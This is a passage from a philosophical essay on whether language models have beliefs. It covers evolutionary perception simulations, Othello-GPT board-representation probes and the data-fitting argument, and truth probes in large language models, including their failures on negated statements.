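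Their evidence comes partly from "interface games", introduced by Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010), in which simulated players with different ways of perceiving compete for territories. In one example, each territory contains between 0 and 100 units of a resource, and the payoff is highest at around 50. The resource might be water, where too little means thirst and too much means drowning. Each player can see only four colours. A "realist" player's colours follow the amount, from red for the lowest quarter to blue for the highest. An "interface" player's colours follow the payoff, with blue for amounts near 50 and red for amounts at either extreme. The realist can estimate how much of the resource is there but can't tell which of the two middle colours is the better choice, while the interface player sees directly which territory is best. Across many versions of the game, players tuned to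 payoff drove the realists to extinction. Realists had a chance only when payoff steadily rose or fell with the amount.

Hoffman and colleagues also describe a simulation by Justin Mark in which the way of perceiving itself evolves. Robots collect cans on a grid whose squares hold from 0 to 10 cans. The payoffs for these eleven amounts, in points, are 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. A robot's genes determine whether it sees each amount as red or green. After 500 generations, the successful robots saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and squares with 2 to 8 cans in the other. If all amounts are equally common, the squares with 2 to 8 cans yield about 6.6 points on average and the others yield 0.5. If the robots had instead divided the squares into those with up to five cans and those with more, the averages would have been 4.8 and 3.8, so the colours would have been of little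 use in choosing where to forage.

Hoffman and colleagues call perception "veridical" if it preserves structure in the world, such as the order from fewer cans to more. The robots' colours don't preserve that order, because the same colour covers both very small and very large amounts. But teleosemantics gives the colours a different content. If green leads a robot to pick up the cans, and doing so benefits the robot when there are between two and eight, then green represents a square worth visiting. A robot that sees green on a square with three cans is right that the square is worth visiting. The simulation therefore shows that a creature may accurately perceive how useful something is to it rather than how much of it there is, not that selection produces false perceptions.

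Hoffman and colleagues draw a much more radical conclusion, that space, time and physical objects as we perceive them don't reflect the structure of reality. They still think we should take our perceptions seriously, since a person who treats a snake as a harmless icon may die. In their view, we can do that without supposing that anything in reality is long and brown.

### More goals, more accurate perception

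Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, point out that the earlier simulations gave each creature only one goal. They imagine a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs but finds the best food in fresh water. If the frog's perception sorted pools only by how good they were for eggs, very fresh and very salty pools would look the same, and the frog would have trouble finding food.

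The pools might look one way to the frog when it was hungry and another when it was ready to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues doubt that human perception works like this, because the Müller-Lyer illusion persists even when people know the lines are equal. They acknowledge that psychologists still dispute how far goals and knowledge affect perception, so they make their argument conditional on perception being inflexible.

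They tested it by adapting Mark's simulation, keeping its eleven amounts of a resource and two colours. A way of perceiving counted as veridical if it divided the amounts at a single point, such as red for 1 to 5 and green for 6 to 11. Each simulation started with 1,000 agents whose ways of perceiving were random. In every generation the agents made 100 choices, and those that earned more left more offspring, with occasional mutations. An agent always knew, and could act on, the payoffs for the current choice, but it saw each amount in the same colour whichever payoffs applied. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks.

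| Number of possible tasks | Simulations in which a veridical strategy became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The variety of the tasks mattered as well as their number. In a second set of simulations with only two tasks, non-veridical strategies won 90% of the time when the tasks' payoffs were almost identical. Veridical strategies won 91% of the time when the payoffs overlapped by about half, and every time when they overlapped by only about a tenth.

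Hoffman and Singh wrote in 2012 that they saw no principled reason why adding goals should favour accuracy, though they left the question open until someone had built detailed models. Berke and colleagues' results provide such a reason. Hoffman's group has since published a mathematical proof that creatures tuned to fitness outcompete creatures tuned to truth, but Berke and colleagues say that this work also assumes a single goal. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) objects to the proof on the separate ground that an animal's internal model of nearby space must have roughly the same geometry as the space itself, so that straight lines in the world are nearly straight in the model.

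Berke and colleagues conclude that humans perceive the world as it is, but their simulations can't establish that. In the simulations, an agent counts as veridical even if it can only distinguish small amounts from large ones. The result also depends on similar amounts having similar payoffs, and on the creature facing many more tasks than it has perceptual dimensions. Berke and colleagues accept that the interface theory may be right about an animal with few goals, such as a dung beetle. But they do refute the general claim that selection for usefulness must work against accuracy. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, applies similar reasoning to training on text.

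Papineau reaches a similar view about content by considering Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu. Predators called snorf hunt them at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things, so they climb hills to see the sunrise and escape the snorf, which climb badly. Pietroski thinks the kimu plainly see red, whereas teleosemantics seems to imply that they represent the absence of snorf. Papineau accepts this implication if the state only leads them away from snorf. But if the kimu used the same visual system to find apples and avoid blood, the condition that makes all these activities succeed might well be that something is red.

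The same reasoning should apply to beliefs, which serve an even wider range of purposes. Someone who believes there are lobsters in the bay can use that belief to decide where to put her traps, where to swim or what to tell a rival. These uses have no single payoff in common, but in each she does better if there really are lobsters there. If this reasoning is right, selection for usefulness could give beliefs a truth standard because people use them for so many purposes. Functionalists say that this same range of uses makes them beliefs.

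## Othello-GPT: a board represented in order to predict moves

On Papineau's theory, natural selection gives the leopard call a truth standard because the call does its job only when there is a leopard nearby. Developers train a language model to do a different job, predicting text. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that the model's states could represent the world without having a truth standard, in which case none of them would be beliefs. Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to continue games of Othello, is a good test of their argument because the "world" behind its training data is a single game board, and researchers have looked inside the network for a representation of it.

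In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, which starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The player then flips the trapped discs to her colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the last few moves aren't enough to work out which moves are legal next.

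### Learning from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello games. Each transcript listed the squares where the players put their discs, such as F5, D6 and C3, in order of play. The network was trained to predict each move from the moves before it, so it is a small version of a pre-trained language model, with moves in place of words. The transcripts contained no rules or pictures of a board. The network's weights started at random values, so before training it had no information about the board's layout, not even that C4 lies just below B4.

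One version of Othello-GPT learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. Li and colleagues gave each version unfinished games from outside its training set and checked whether the move it rated most probable was legal. That move was illegal 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the championship version, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

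Memorizing whole games can't explain this success. Every game of Othello opens with one of four moves, and when Li and colleagues removed all the games that open with C5 from the training set, the network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues next trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations. A linear probe, which only multiplies the activations by weights and adds up the results, misclassified at least 20% of squares. A nonlinear probe, which is itself a small neural network, misclassified as few as 1.7%. Always answering "empty" would have misclassified 47%.

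Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that such a result could mislead if the activations record only the list of moves and the probe has learned enough about Othello to compute the board from it. But when Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on an untrained network, whose activations also preserve some information about the moves, the probe misclassified at least 25% of squares. Most of the probe's success therefore depends on something the network acquired in training.

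Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe works if it classifies each square as empty, holding a disc of the player about to move, or holding an opponent's disc. This probe was right about up to 99.6% of squares, whereas a linear probe for black, white and empty never did better than about 75%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy for the first kind of probe and attributes it to the rules about legal moves, which depend only on which discs belong to the player about to move and which to the opponent.

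This finding strengthens the case that the network represents the board, because a linear probe can compute very little itself. It also corrects the account of what the network represents. The network has a state with the content that C4 belongs to the player about to move, rather than that C4 is black, which is the content Li and colleagues looked for.

### Changing the board

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which someone playing Othello hears something call out legal moves, then finds a grid of two sorts of seeds that matches the board. The match suggests that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the game, though the seeds might have nothing to do with the calls. The player could test this by swapping one seed for the other sort and listening for a change in the calls.

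Li and colleagues adjusted Othello-GPT's activations until the probe classified one disc as having the opposite colour, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. They had to repeat the adjustment from layer to layer because later layers partly restored the original board. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at every layer.

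Nanda and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 unfinished games. They counted an error whenever the network's top predictions included a move that was illegal on the altered board or missed one that was legal. Without intervention, the network made an average of 2.72 errors per game, since it was still predicting moves for the original board. The average fell to 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method and to 0.10 with the simpler one. When Nanda and colleagues erased a disc instead of changing its colour, their method reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. The interventions also work for boards that no legal series of moves could produce.

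After such an intervention, a state in the network may represent C4 as empty even though the moves in the transcript put a disc there, and the network then predicts moves as if C4 were empty. The state can therefore be false and still guide predictions as it usually does. Nanda and colleagues describe the intervention as making the model "believe" in a different board, but the experiment shows only that the network uses the state to predict moves.

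### How coherent the board is

Later work has extended these findings to other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Without labelled examples, they matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and they found that different models had learned similar features. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes similar results for chess, where editing the features that represent pieces changes the predicted moves. It defines a world model roughly as an internal state that changes with the hidden state of the world and from which a system can calculate its predictions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also treats Othello-GPT as having learned a hidden model of the board and rules from moves alone.

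*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues' results do not always fit this order. They compared the earliest layer at which the whole board was correct with the earliest at which the predicted moves were correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct first, and this happened more often towards the end. By then few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves, so the network may be able to use a shortcut, such as checking which discs surround an empty square. It still uses its model of the board late in the game, since changing that model changes the predictions as expected, with only 0.11 errors on average.

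Othello-GPT also can't update a board one move at a time, as a person reading a transcript could. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this, and Othello-GPT has eight. It must compute the current position in some more direct way.

Even a probe that is right about 99.6% of squares gets an average of one square wrong in every four boards, and either the probe or the network might be at fault. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Vafa and colleagues developed stricter tests in 2024, inspired by a theorem about which sequences of symbols lead to the same state. A network that represents the board coherently should allow the same continuations after two different series of moves that reach the same position. Vafa and colleagues found that models that do well on the usual tests can still differ in how coherent their internal models are. Goldstein and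 Levinstein add that the rules of Othello are much like a grammar, which allows some sequences and excludes others. Learning them may therefore be poor evidence that a network could model physical causes.

These limits affect how much of the game the network represents and how reliably, but they cast little doubt on the claim that it represents the board at all. It has states that correspond to particular squares, and those states affect its predictions in the right way. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that the network represents the board, because they grant for the sake of argument that language models represent the world.

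### The data-fitting argument

Hofweber and colleagues argue as follows that a pre-trained model has no beliefs:

1. What would make an internal state defective depends on what the state is supposed to do.
2. Training determines what a pre-trained model's states are supposed to do, which is to help the model assign the right probabilities to the next token.
3. A false but simpler model of the world might help with this as much as a true one would. If it did, its falsehood would not make it defective.
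4. So a false content is never enough to make one of the model's states defective. In other words, none of them has a truth standard.
5. A false content is always enough to make a belief defective.
6. So none of the model's states is a belief.

On this view, the states have a data-fitting standard of correctness, so a state is defective only if it makes the model worse at predicting its training data. Hofweber and colleagues accept that true representations will probably help a model predict text, but they deny that the purpose of the representations is to be true. They also allow that the argument may not cover models that developers fine-tune for truthfulness, connect to a camera, or train on text chosen for its truth.

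The end of an Othello game shows that a state can meet a data-fitting standard but fail a truth standard. Suppose that every square is full except the corner H8. A disc placed there is legal only if it traps discs along the row, column or diagonal that ends in that corner. C4 lies on none of these lines, so its disc doesn't affect whether the last move is legal. Now suppose that the network represents C4 as belonging to the player about to move, when it belongs to her opponent. The content is false, but the prediction is as good as it would be if the content were true.

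If Hofweber and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT's state has done everything it was supposed to do, even though it is false. A spectator who believed the same thing about C4 would be mistaken, whether or not she cared about the game.

### Truth as a means to another goal

Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann had already replied to a related argument against belief in language models in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), a paper that mostly tests probes for truth. Emily Bender, Murray Shanahan and others had pointed out that a language model only predicts which words follow which, and Shanahan inferred that its internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to whether those words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this inference is a mistake, because being able to distinguish truth from falsehood might be very useful for predicting the next word.

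They compare the model to an investor who cares only about the return on her money. She needs beliefs about companies to decide what to buy, so her aiming only at profit doesn't mean she has none. In decision theory, too, an agent who cares only about getting what she wants uses beliefs to choose between actions.

Othello-GPT supports their reply. Li and colleagues trained it only to predict moves, and to do this it came to represent a hidden variable, the board, mostly accurately. But Levinstein and Herrmann don't claim that every system trained for prediction must track the truth. They cite evolutionary models in which misperceiving the payoffs of an interaction is an advantage, and others in which a creature does better not to learn from its surroundings at all. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question, which depends partly on which hidden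 variables a model uses to predict text.

However, tracking the truth is different from having truth as a standard. A state tracks the truth if it tends to change as the facts change. Irene's confidence that she will recover doesn't track the truth, but it still seems defective if she dies. The man who lets himself imagine that someone loves him, but only when she really does, imagines in a way that tracks the truth, though imagining has no truth standard. Hofweber and colleagues can therefore agree with Levinstein and Herrmann that prediction favors accurate representations of the world in a network, and still deny that these representations have a truth standard.

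The investor example does count against one defence of the data-fitting argument, which is that no part of a system can have truth as its standard if the whole system has some other goal. The investor's goal is profit, yet her belief that a company is solvent is still defective if the company is bankrupt, even if its shares happen to rise. The same can be true of instruments. A brewer may buy a thermometer only to make better beer, but if it shows 18 degrees when the vat is at 22, the reading is wrong however good the beer is.

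Hofweber and colleagues could reply that these standards have a source besides the further goal. The thermometer's makers designed it to measure temperature, and the investor already had beliefs before she bought any shares. For Othello-GPT's states, the only source would be training for prediction. The dispute is then about whether that training can itself give part of a network the function of representing the board correctly.

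### What training selects

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a network's states functions, much as natural selection gives functions to an animal's states. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error in its predictions. A set of weights that reduces error tends to persist, and its role in reducing error determines its function. Mutations are random and these adjustments aren't, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this difference matters. In both cases, optimisation lets us distinguish a state that is working as it should from one that isn't.

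They also think that representing the world can be a means to prediction. A model predicting the next word of a physics textbook, for example, would benefit from representing some physics. On their view, training for prediction can therefore select for the ability to track features of the world.

If this is right, Papineau's account of the leopard call also applies to Othello-GPT. Earlier layers produce the state that represents C4, and later layers use it. When the state represents C4 as holding an opponent's disc, the later layers raise the probability of moves that would trap that disc. Training preserved this response because of how it improves the network's predictions, and it improves them in that way only if C4 does hold an opponent's disc. On Papineau's theory, that condition is the state's content, so the state has a truth standard in the same weak sense as the leopard call. The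 state for C4 at the end of the game would be defective even though things turned out well, like the thirsty monkey's belief about the dry stream.

This conflicts with the third premise of the data-fitting argument, which Hofweber and colleagues support by considering a false world model that fits the data as well as a true one. Training would presumably have kept such a model if it had arisen, but that doesn't determine the function of what training actually kept. If animals had evolved another way of circulating blood, selection might have preserved that instead, but the heart's function is still to pump. Similarly, training kept Othello-GPT's state for C4 because that state was usually right about C4, and that would still be true if a different network succeeded with a false board.

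The premise might still hold for the other network. Suppose it saves computation by no longer updating squares that can't affect a legal move for the rest of the game. It would then often represent a disc on such a square as the colour it was before a player flipped it, because this made prediction easier. Hofweber and colleagues would say that the network's board is false but works exactly as it should. On Papineau's theory, however, if the later layers use the state for C4 only while C4 can affect a move, the state's content concerns C4 only during that part of the game, so it isn't false afterwards. The colours that the can-collecting robots saw counted as accurate for a similar reason.

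Hofweber and colleagues can describe the second network's board as false only if something other than function determines its content. They could say that the network's states represent a board because they share its structure, as a map shares the structure of a landscape. A map with out-of-date roads is inaccurate even if nobody needs those roads. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that shared structure may not be enough to determine what a state represents, since many different things can have the same structure. Still, one can consistently hold that structure determines what a state represents while function determines what it is supposed to do. The data-fitting argument depends on some combination of this kind, which Hofweber and colleagues don't defend because they take it for granted that the states have contents.

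They could also question whether the state for C4 has its own function. Papineau could assign the frog's prey-catching system a specific function because it is separate from the frog's stomach. In a neural network, training adjusts all the weights together to reduce a single measure of error. One might therefore say that the state's only function is to improve predictions, so a mistake about C4 that doesn't affect them is harmless. But the interventions show that the states for different squares make different contributions, and researchers can change one without changing the rest of the board. That is some reason to assign them separate functions, though the boundaries between them are less clear than those between organs.

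Hofweber and colleagues' remaining reply is that the state's accuracy matters only as a means to fitting the data, since the "instrumental goal is still learning the data, not the truth." But the leopard call exists because it keeps monkeys alive, so if a standard didn't count when it served some further end, the call would have no truth standard either. The same would apply to human beliefs if their truth standard comes from natural selection. A normativist might say that the standard for human belief comes from the concept of belief instead. Hofweber and colleagues can't easily give that answer, because they rely on what a state is supposed to do when they deny that a pre-trained model's states have a truth standard.

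### Which distinctions prediction preserves

How often could a false or incomplete picture of the world predict text as well as an accurate one? Dalla Riva gives a mathematical answer for an idealised case. There is a finite set of possible states of the world, and each makes some continuations of a text more likely than others. An encoding gives every world state a code, but it may give several states the same code. A predictor then uses the code and the preceding text to assign probabilities to the next token. Dalla Riva proves that the lowest average error such a predictor can achieve is the sum of two quantities:

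lowest error = uncertainty that remains given the exact world state + cost of merging world states

The second quantity is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states that make the same next tokens likely in training contexts. An ideal predictor must therefore preserve every distinction that affects the training text and can discard the rest.

Suppose the bridge in a seaside town is open on half of days. When it is open, few people take the ferry, and a local report that begins "The ferry was" continues with "empty" 90% of the time and "full" 10% of the time. When the bridge is closed, these percentages are reversed. We can measure a predictor's error on each word in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it assigned to the word that came next.

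If the encoding keeps the two states apart, the predictor can use the right odds every day, and its average error is

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

If the encoding merges the states, the most accurate prediction gives each word a probability of one half. The average error is then 1 bit, about 0.53 bits more than if the encoding kept the states separate. If only 1 in 100 contexts depends on the bridge, merging raises the average error by about 0.005 bits. If no text in the training data depends on it, merging doesn't raise the error at all.

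Dalla Riva also considers a predictor that is penalized for complexity, which may do better to drop a distinction even if it has some predictive value. Keeping two equally likely states apart adds 1 bit of complexity. If the penalty is 0.01 per bit, the predictor should keep the states apart when this improves prediction by 0.53 bits, but merge them when it improves prediction by only 0.005 bits. Nobody has shown that ordinary training imposes exactly this penalty, and Dalla Riva doesn't claim that it does.

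Dalla Riva also tested whether small transformers predicted code in Lisp, a language full of nested brackets, more accurately when the brackets were properly balanced than when they were scrambled. Models trained on code without any brackets showed essentially no difference, with a gap in error of −0.002. The gap was 0.46 when a tenth of the training code kept its brackets and 0.78 when all of it did. None of the training data labelled code as balanced or unbalanced, and the models learned the distinction because it helped them predict ordinary code.

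The theorem helps explain why Othello-GPT represents the board. For most of a game, changing one disc changes which moves are legal now or later, so a network that represented both boards the same way would predict less well. But when only H8 is empty, two boards that differ only at C4 allow the same last move, so an ideal predictor can treat them as the same without predicting less well. The theorem applies to writers' false opinions as well as to facts. If those opinions affect what people write, an ideal predictor has to distinguish between states of the world that differ in them.

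Dalla Riva's theorem shows that an encoding can merge some states without increasing the predictor's error, but this doesn't establish the third premise of the data-fitting argument, because merging two states isn't the same as representing something false. If the encoding gives an open and a closed bridge the same code, the code contains no information about whether the bridge is open, so it can't be wrong about that. Suppose instead that the encoding keeps the states apart but swaps their codes, and the predictor changes its use of the codes to match. The error stays exactly the same, and the swapped codes represent the bridge no less accurately than the original ones. The theorem concerns which states an encoding distinguishes, not what its codes represent as being so, so one would still need a theory of content to identify a false world model that fits the data perfectly.

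The theorem doesn't support the opposite conclusion either, that an ideal predictor's states must have a truth standard. An ideal predictor has to preserve distinctions in the world, but the theorem measures only prediction error. A predictor that merges the two states of the bridge does worse by 0.53 bits, which is a failure by a data-fitting standard. Whether it also fails by another standard depends on what its parts are supposed to do, which the theorem leaves open. Dalla Riva says explicitly that preserving the distinctions a task requires is not the same as honesty or understanding. The theorem also describes the best possible predictor and doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

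### A representation with one use

The data-fitting argument may therefore fail for Othello-GPT. If training gave the state for C4 the function of being right about C4, that state has a truth standard. That alone wouldn't make it a belief, because Ruth's experience of the Müller-Lyer lines and the vervets' alarm calls seem to have truth standards without being beliefs. To decide whether Othello-GPT believes anything about the board, we also need to know what the state does.

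Othello-GPT's representation of the board meets some of the conditions that philosophers have proposed for belief. Helton requires that beliefs be capable of revision. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can satisfy this requirement even though their weights don't change after training, because their activations still respond to new information in the input. Othello-GPT's representation changes with every move, and when Li and colleagues altered it, later layers partly undid the alterations by drawing on the network's other activations. But updating a board after a new move isn't the same as discovering that one was wrong about the old board, and the partial corrections are at best a very limited form of revision. Responding to evidence also isn't enough to make a state a belief, since a guess about a playing card can do that too.

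Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that language models have beliefs. The theories of belief they discuss also require stable dispositions to act in pursuit of goals, and in 2024 they found the evidence for these inconclusive even in ChatGPT. Othello-GPT is a much weaker candidate, because the version trained on random games learned to predict legal moves, whether good or bad, and so doesn't play to win.

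A functionalist can therefore deny that Othello-GPT has beliefs without relying on the data-fitting argument. Othello-GPT can use its representation of the board only to predict the next move. That representation serves a single task, like the state that triggers a frog's snapping or the state that registers a dot on the retina in Stich's example. A person who believes that C4 holds a white disc, by contrast, can use that belief to plan an attack, count the score or tell a friend who is winning.

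## Signals of truth and falsehood inside language models

Unlike Othello-GPT, a large language model is trained on sentences about cities, animals, companies and most other things people write about, and it might predict text better if it registered which sentences are true. When such a model processes a statement like "Tripoli is a city in Libya" or "Rome is the name of a country", a probe can often classify the statement as true or false from the model's activations alone.

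Some researchers say that these probes read a model's beliefs. According to Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025), a probe that does so must find an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, together with other information, to determine its output. Such a tag would be a representational state, because a model could tag a false sentence as true. It is less clear whether the probes have found such tags, and whether a wrong tag would be defective just because it was wrong.

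### How a probe finds a truth direction

Researchers train a truth probe using statements labelled true or false, chosen so that the labels are not in dispute. They take the model's activations at one layer for the last word of each statement. Information in these models flows only forwards through the text, so only the activations at the end can depend on the whole statement. Training the probe does not change the language model.

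The activations for one word are a list of thousands of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose there were only two dimensions, with the true statements clustered around (3, 1) and the false ones around (1, 2). The arrow from the centre of the false statements to the centre of the true ones, (2, −1), is a truth direction. To find how far along it a statement lies, we multiply the statement's coordinates by 2 and −1 and add the results. A statement at (3, 1) scores 5 and a statement at (1, 2) scores 0, so a probe could classify statements scoring above 2.5 as true.

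Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that large language models represent truth along approximately straight lines. They used the direction from the average of a model's internal activations for false statements to the average for true ones. Other linear probes find their direction by gradual training.

### Early probes and negated statements

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell published one of the first truth probes in 2023. They wrote 6,084 statements on six subjects, trained small neural networks on five of the subjects and tested them on the sixth. The probes did well on subjects left out of their training, which suggested that the probes were detecting something more general than facts about particular subjects.

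Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to do without labels. They gave their probe pairs of opposite statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trained it to give one of them a high score and the other a low one. If *p* is the score of the plain statement and *q* the score of its negation, the probe's error on the pair is

(1 − *p* − *q*)² + min(*p*, *q*)².

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term stops the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. It is 0.16 for scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 for scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Burns and colleagues' probes often reached accuracies above 80%, slightly higher than the accuracies of the models' own answers.

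Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt both methods for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements, since Azaria and Mitchell's data had contained almost none. The table shows how often the labelled probes were right, with the range over three layers of the model.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements, after training on affirmative statements about other subjects | 81–83% | 72–77% |
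| Negated statements, after the same training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on all the affirmative statements and on negated statements about the other subject | 53–60% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have been right about half the time. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have classified only 18% of them correctly, because it would have been wrong about the negation of every statement it had previously classified correctly. The actual results fell between 18% and chance. Even probes trained on every fact in its affirmative form, along with hundreds of negated statements about companies, did little better than chance.

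Burns and colleagues' method did no better in this test, with accuracies between 50% and 57%. The probe had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, it gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.968 and negated statements 0.035. A probe that gives every affirmative statement 1 and every negated statement 0 has no error by the formula above, but it contains no information about what is true. Burns and colleagues had adjusted the activations to prevent this, but the adjustment did not work on these statements.

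Later probes handle negation much better. *Social Priors* (2026) uses Bürger's method, which splits the difference between true and false statements into two vectors. G is the same for all statements, while P reverses when a statement is negated. The difference between true and false is therefore G + P for affirmative statements and G − P for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements will learn the direction G + P. If G and P are perpendicular and have lengths *g* and *h*, this probe separates true from false affirmative statements by an amount proportional to *g*² + *h*², but negated ones by *g*² − *h*². When *h* is larger than *g*, the probe scores false negated statements above true ones. This could explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes sometimes did worse than chance.

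*Social Priors* fitted G alone, using statements about cities, translations from Spanish, and the negations of both. In the model Qwen3-32B, this direction ranked true statements above false ones essentially without exception, whether affirmative or negated. On 200 new statements in 15 further-trained versions of the model, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the version. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that probes trained only on simple statements can work on logically more complex ones and on answers to questions. So the failure on negations was a fault in particular probes and doesn't show that language models lack a general signal for truth.

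### What else an accurate probe could be reading

Levinstein and Herrmann had a further objection, which better results on negations don't remove. A probe learns to predict labels, and many properties other than truth may match the labels almost perfectly. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 statements, and common opinion agrees with the truth on 950 of them. A probe that detected common opinion perfectly would classify 95% of the statements correctly as true or false. It would be more accurate than a probe that responded to truth but made 70 mistakes.

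To separate these two probes, researchers need statements on which truth and common opinion differ. On the 50 such statements in this test set, the opinion probe is wrong every time. A better test set would have 250 statements of each of four kinds:

- true and widely believed, such as "Paris is in France";
- true and widely disbelieved, such as "A day on Venus is longer than a year on Venus";
- false and widely believed, such as "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon";
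- false and widely disbelieved, such as "Penguins live in the Sahara".

On this test set, the opinion probe would be right only half the time.

Some rival properties, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example of acceptance by the scientific community, are harder to separate from truth. Nobody can collect a reliable list of falsehoods that all scientists now accept, because anyone who could identify them would already have corrected the scientists. Researchers also have to leave out disputed claims, such as whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, though people would most like to know what a model believes about these.

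Requiring the scores to be consistent doesn't solve the problem either. The probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, added to the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, always comes to 1. A signal for "true and commonly believed" can therefore satisfy the same law of probability as a signal for truth.

Recent work has built test sets that help distinguish truth from other properties a probe might detect. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) includes statements whose truth conflicts with the probability the model assigns to the text, what an assigned character believes, or what the instructions require. It includes them because many probes failed to detect false statements by models playing characters with false views. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a probe withholds a verdict on statements that are neither true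 nor false, or that the model could not have learned about. A probe that confidently classifies those statements is probably responding to something other than truth.

### How prediction could produce a truth signal

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a simple artificial language in which a model can predict text better by registering what is true. Each example contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "Paris France Rome Italy". In most examples both attributes are right, but in a small fraction random noise corrupts both. This imitates how people who have said one false thing tend to say another.

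Suppose there are 100 attributes, and one example in ten has both attributes replaced by wrong ones. A model that has learned the facts can check the first pair. If it is right, the model can predict the second attribute with certainty. If it is wrong, the model should spread its prediction over the 99 wrong attributes. Its average error is then

0.1 × log₂(99) ≈ 0.66 bits.

A model that knows the facts but doesn't check the first pair has to give the right attribute a probability of 0.9 every time and divide the remaining 0.1 among the others. Its average error is

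0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(990) ≈ 1.13 bits.

Training for prediction therefore favours a signal that marks the first pair as true or false, even though no example is labelled true or false. It is a further question whether the signal is defective when it marks a false pair as true, and the same question arose about Othello-GPT in the data-fitting argument.

This explanation suggests that the signal's function might be to help predict text, by indicating whether the source is reliable. A model would also predict ordinary text better if it registered other things about the source, including what the speaker thinks. A signal that began as a guide to what a speaker will say next might follow the truth only when the speaker is well informed.

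### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose judging whether a representation counts as a belief by its accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each comes in degrees, and they think calling the representation a belief is more helpful the better it does on all four.

They require accuracy only on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. If beliefs are to explain why a model performs well, most of them ought to be true. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and can discover the speaker's mistakes only later. They consider requiring instead that the beliefs be reasonable given the training data, which would allow for a model whose developers had trained it on falsehoods. They reject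 this because reasonableness is much harder to test.

A representation is coherent if it is consistent across logically related sentences. If a model tags "Paris is in France" as true, it should tag "Paris is not in France" as false. It should also give "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same tag. The method that reads the tag should also work on sentences combined with others, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

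Uniformity means that the representation has the same form whatever the subject. If one direction marked truth about cities and an unrelated one marked truth about numbers, researchers couldn't use either to find out what the model believed about medicine. Herrmann and Levinstein admit they include this criterion mainly because it is useful to investigators. They say that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single representation of truth.

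The use criterion requires the model to rely on the representation, in a way appropriate to belief, when it determines its output. In their earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann explained the need for this with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise or fall. The investor can make excellent forecasts by reversing everything his uncle says, but those forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, because the uncle buys shares according to his own wrong forecasts. Similarly, a probe might extract true information that the model itself never uses.

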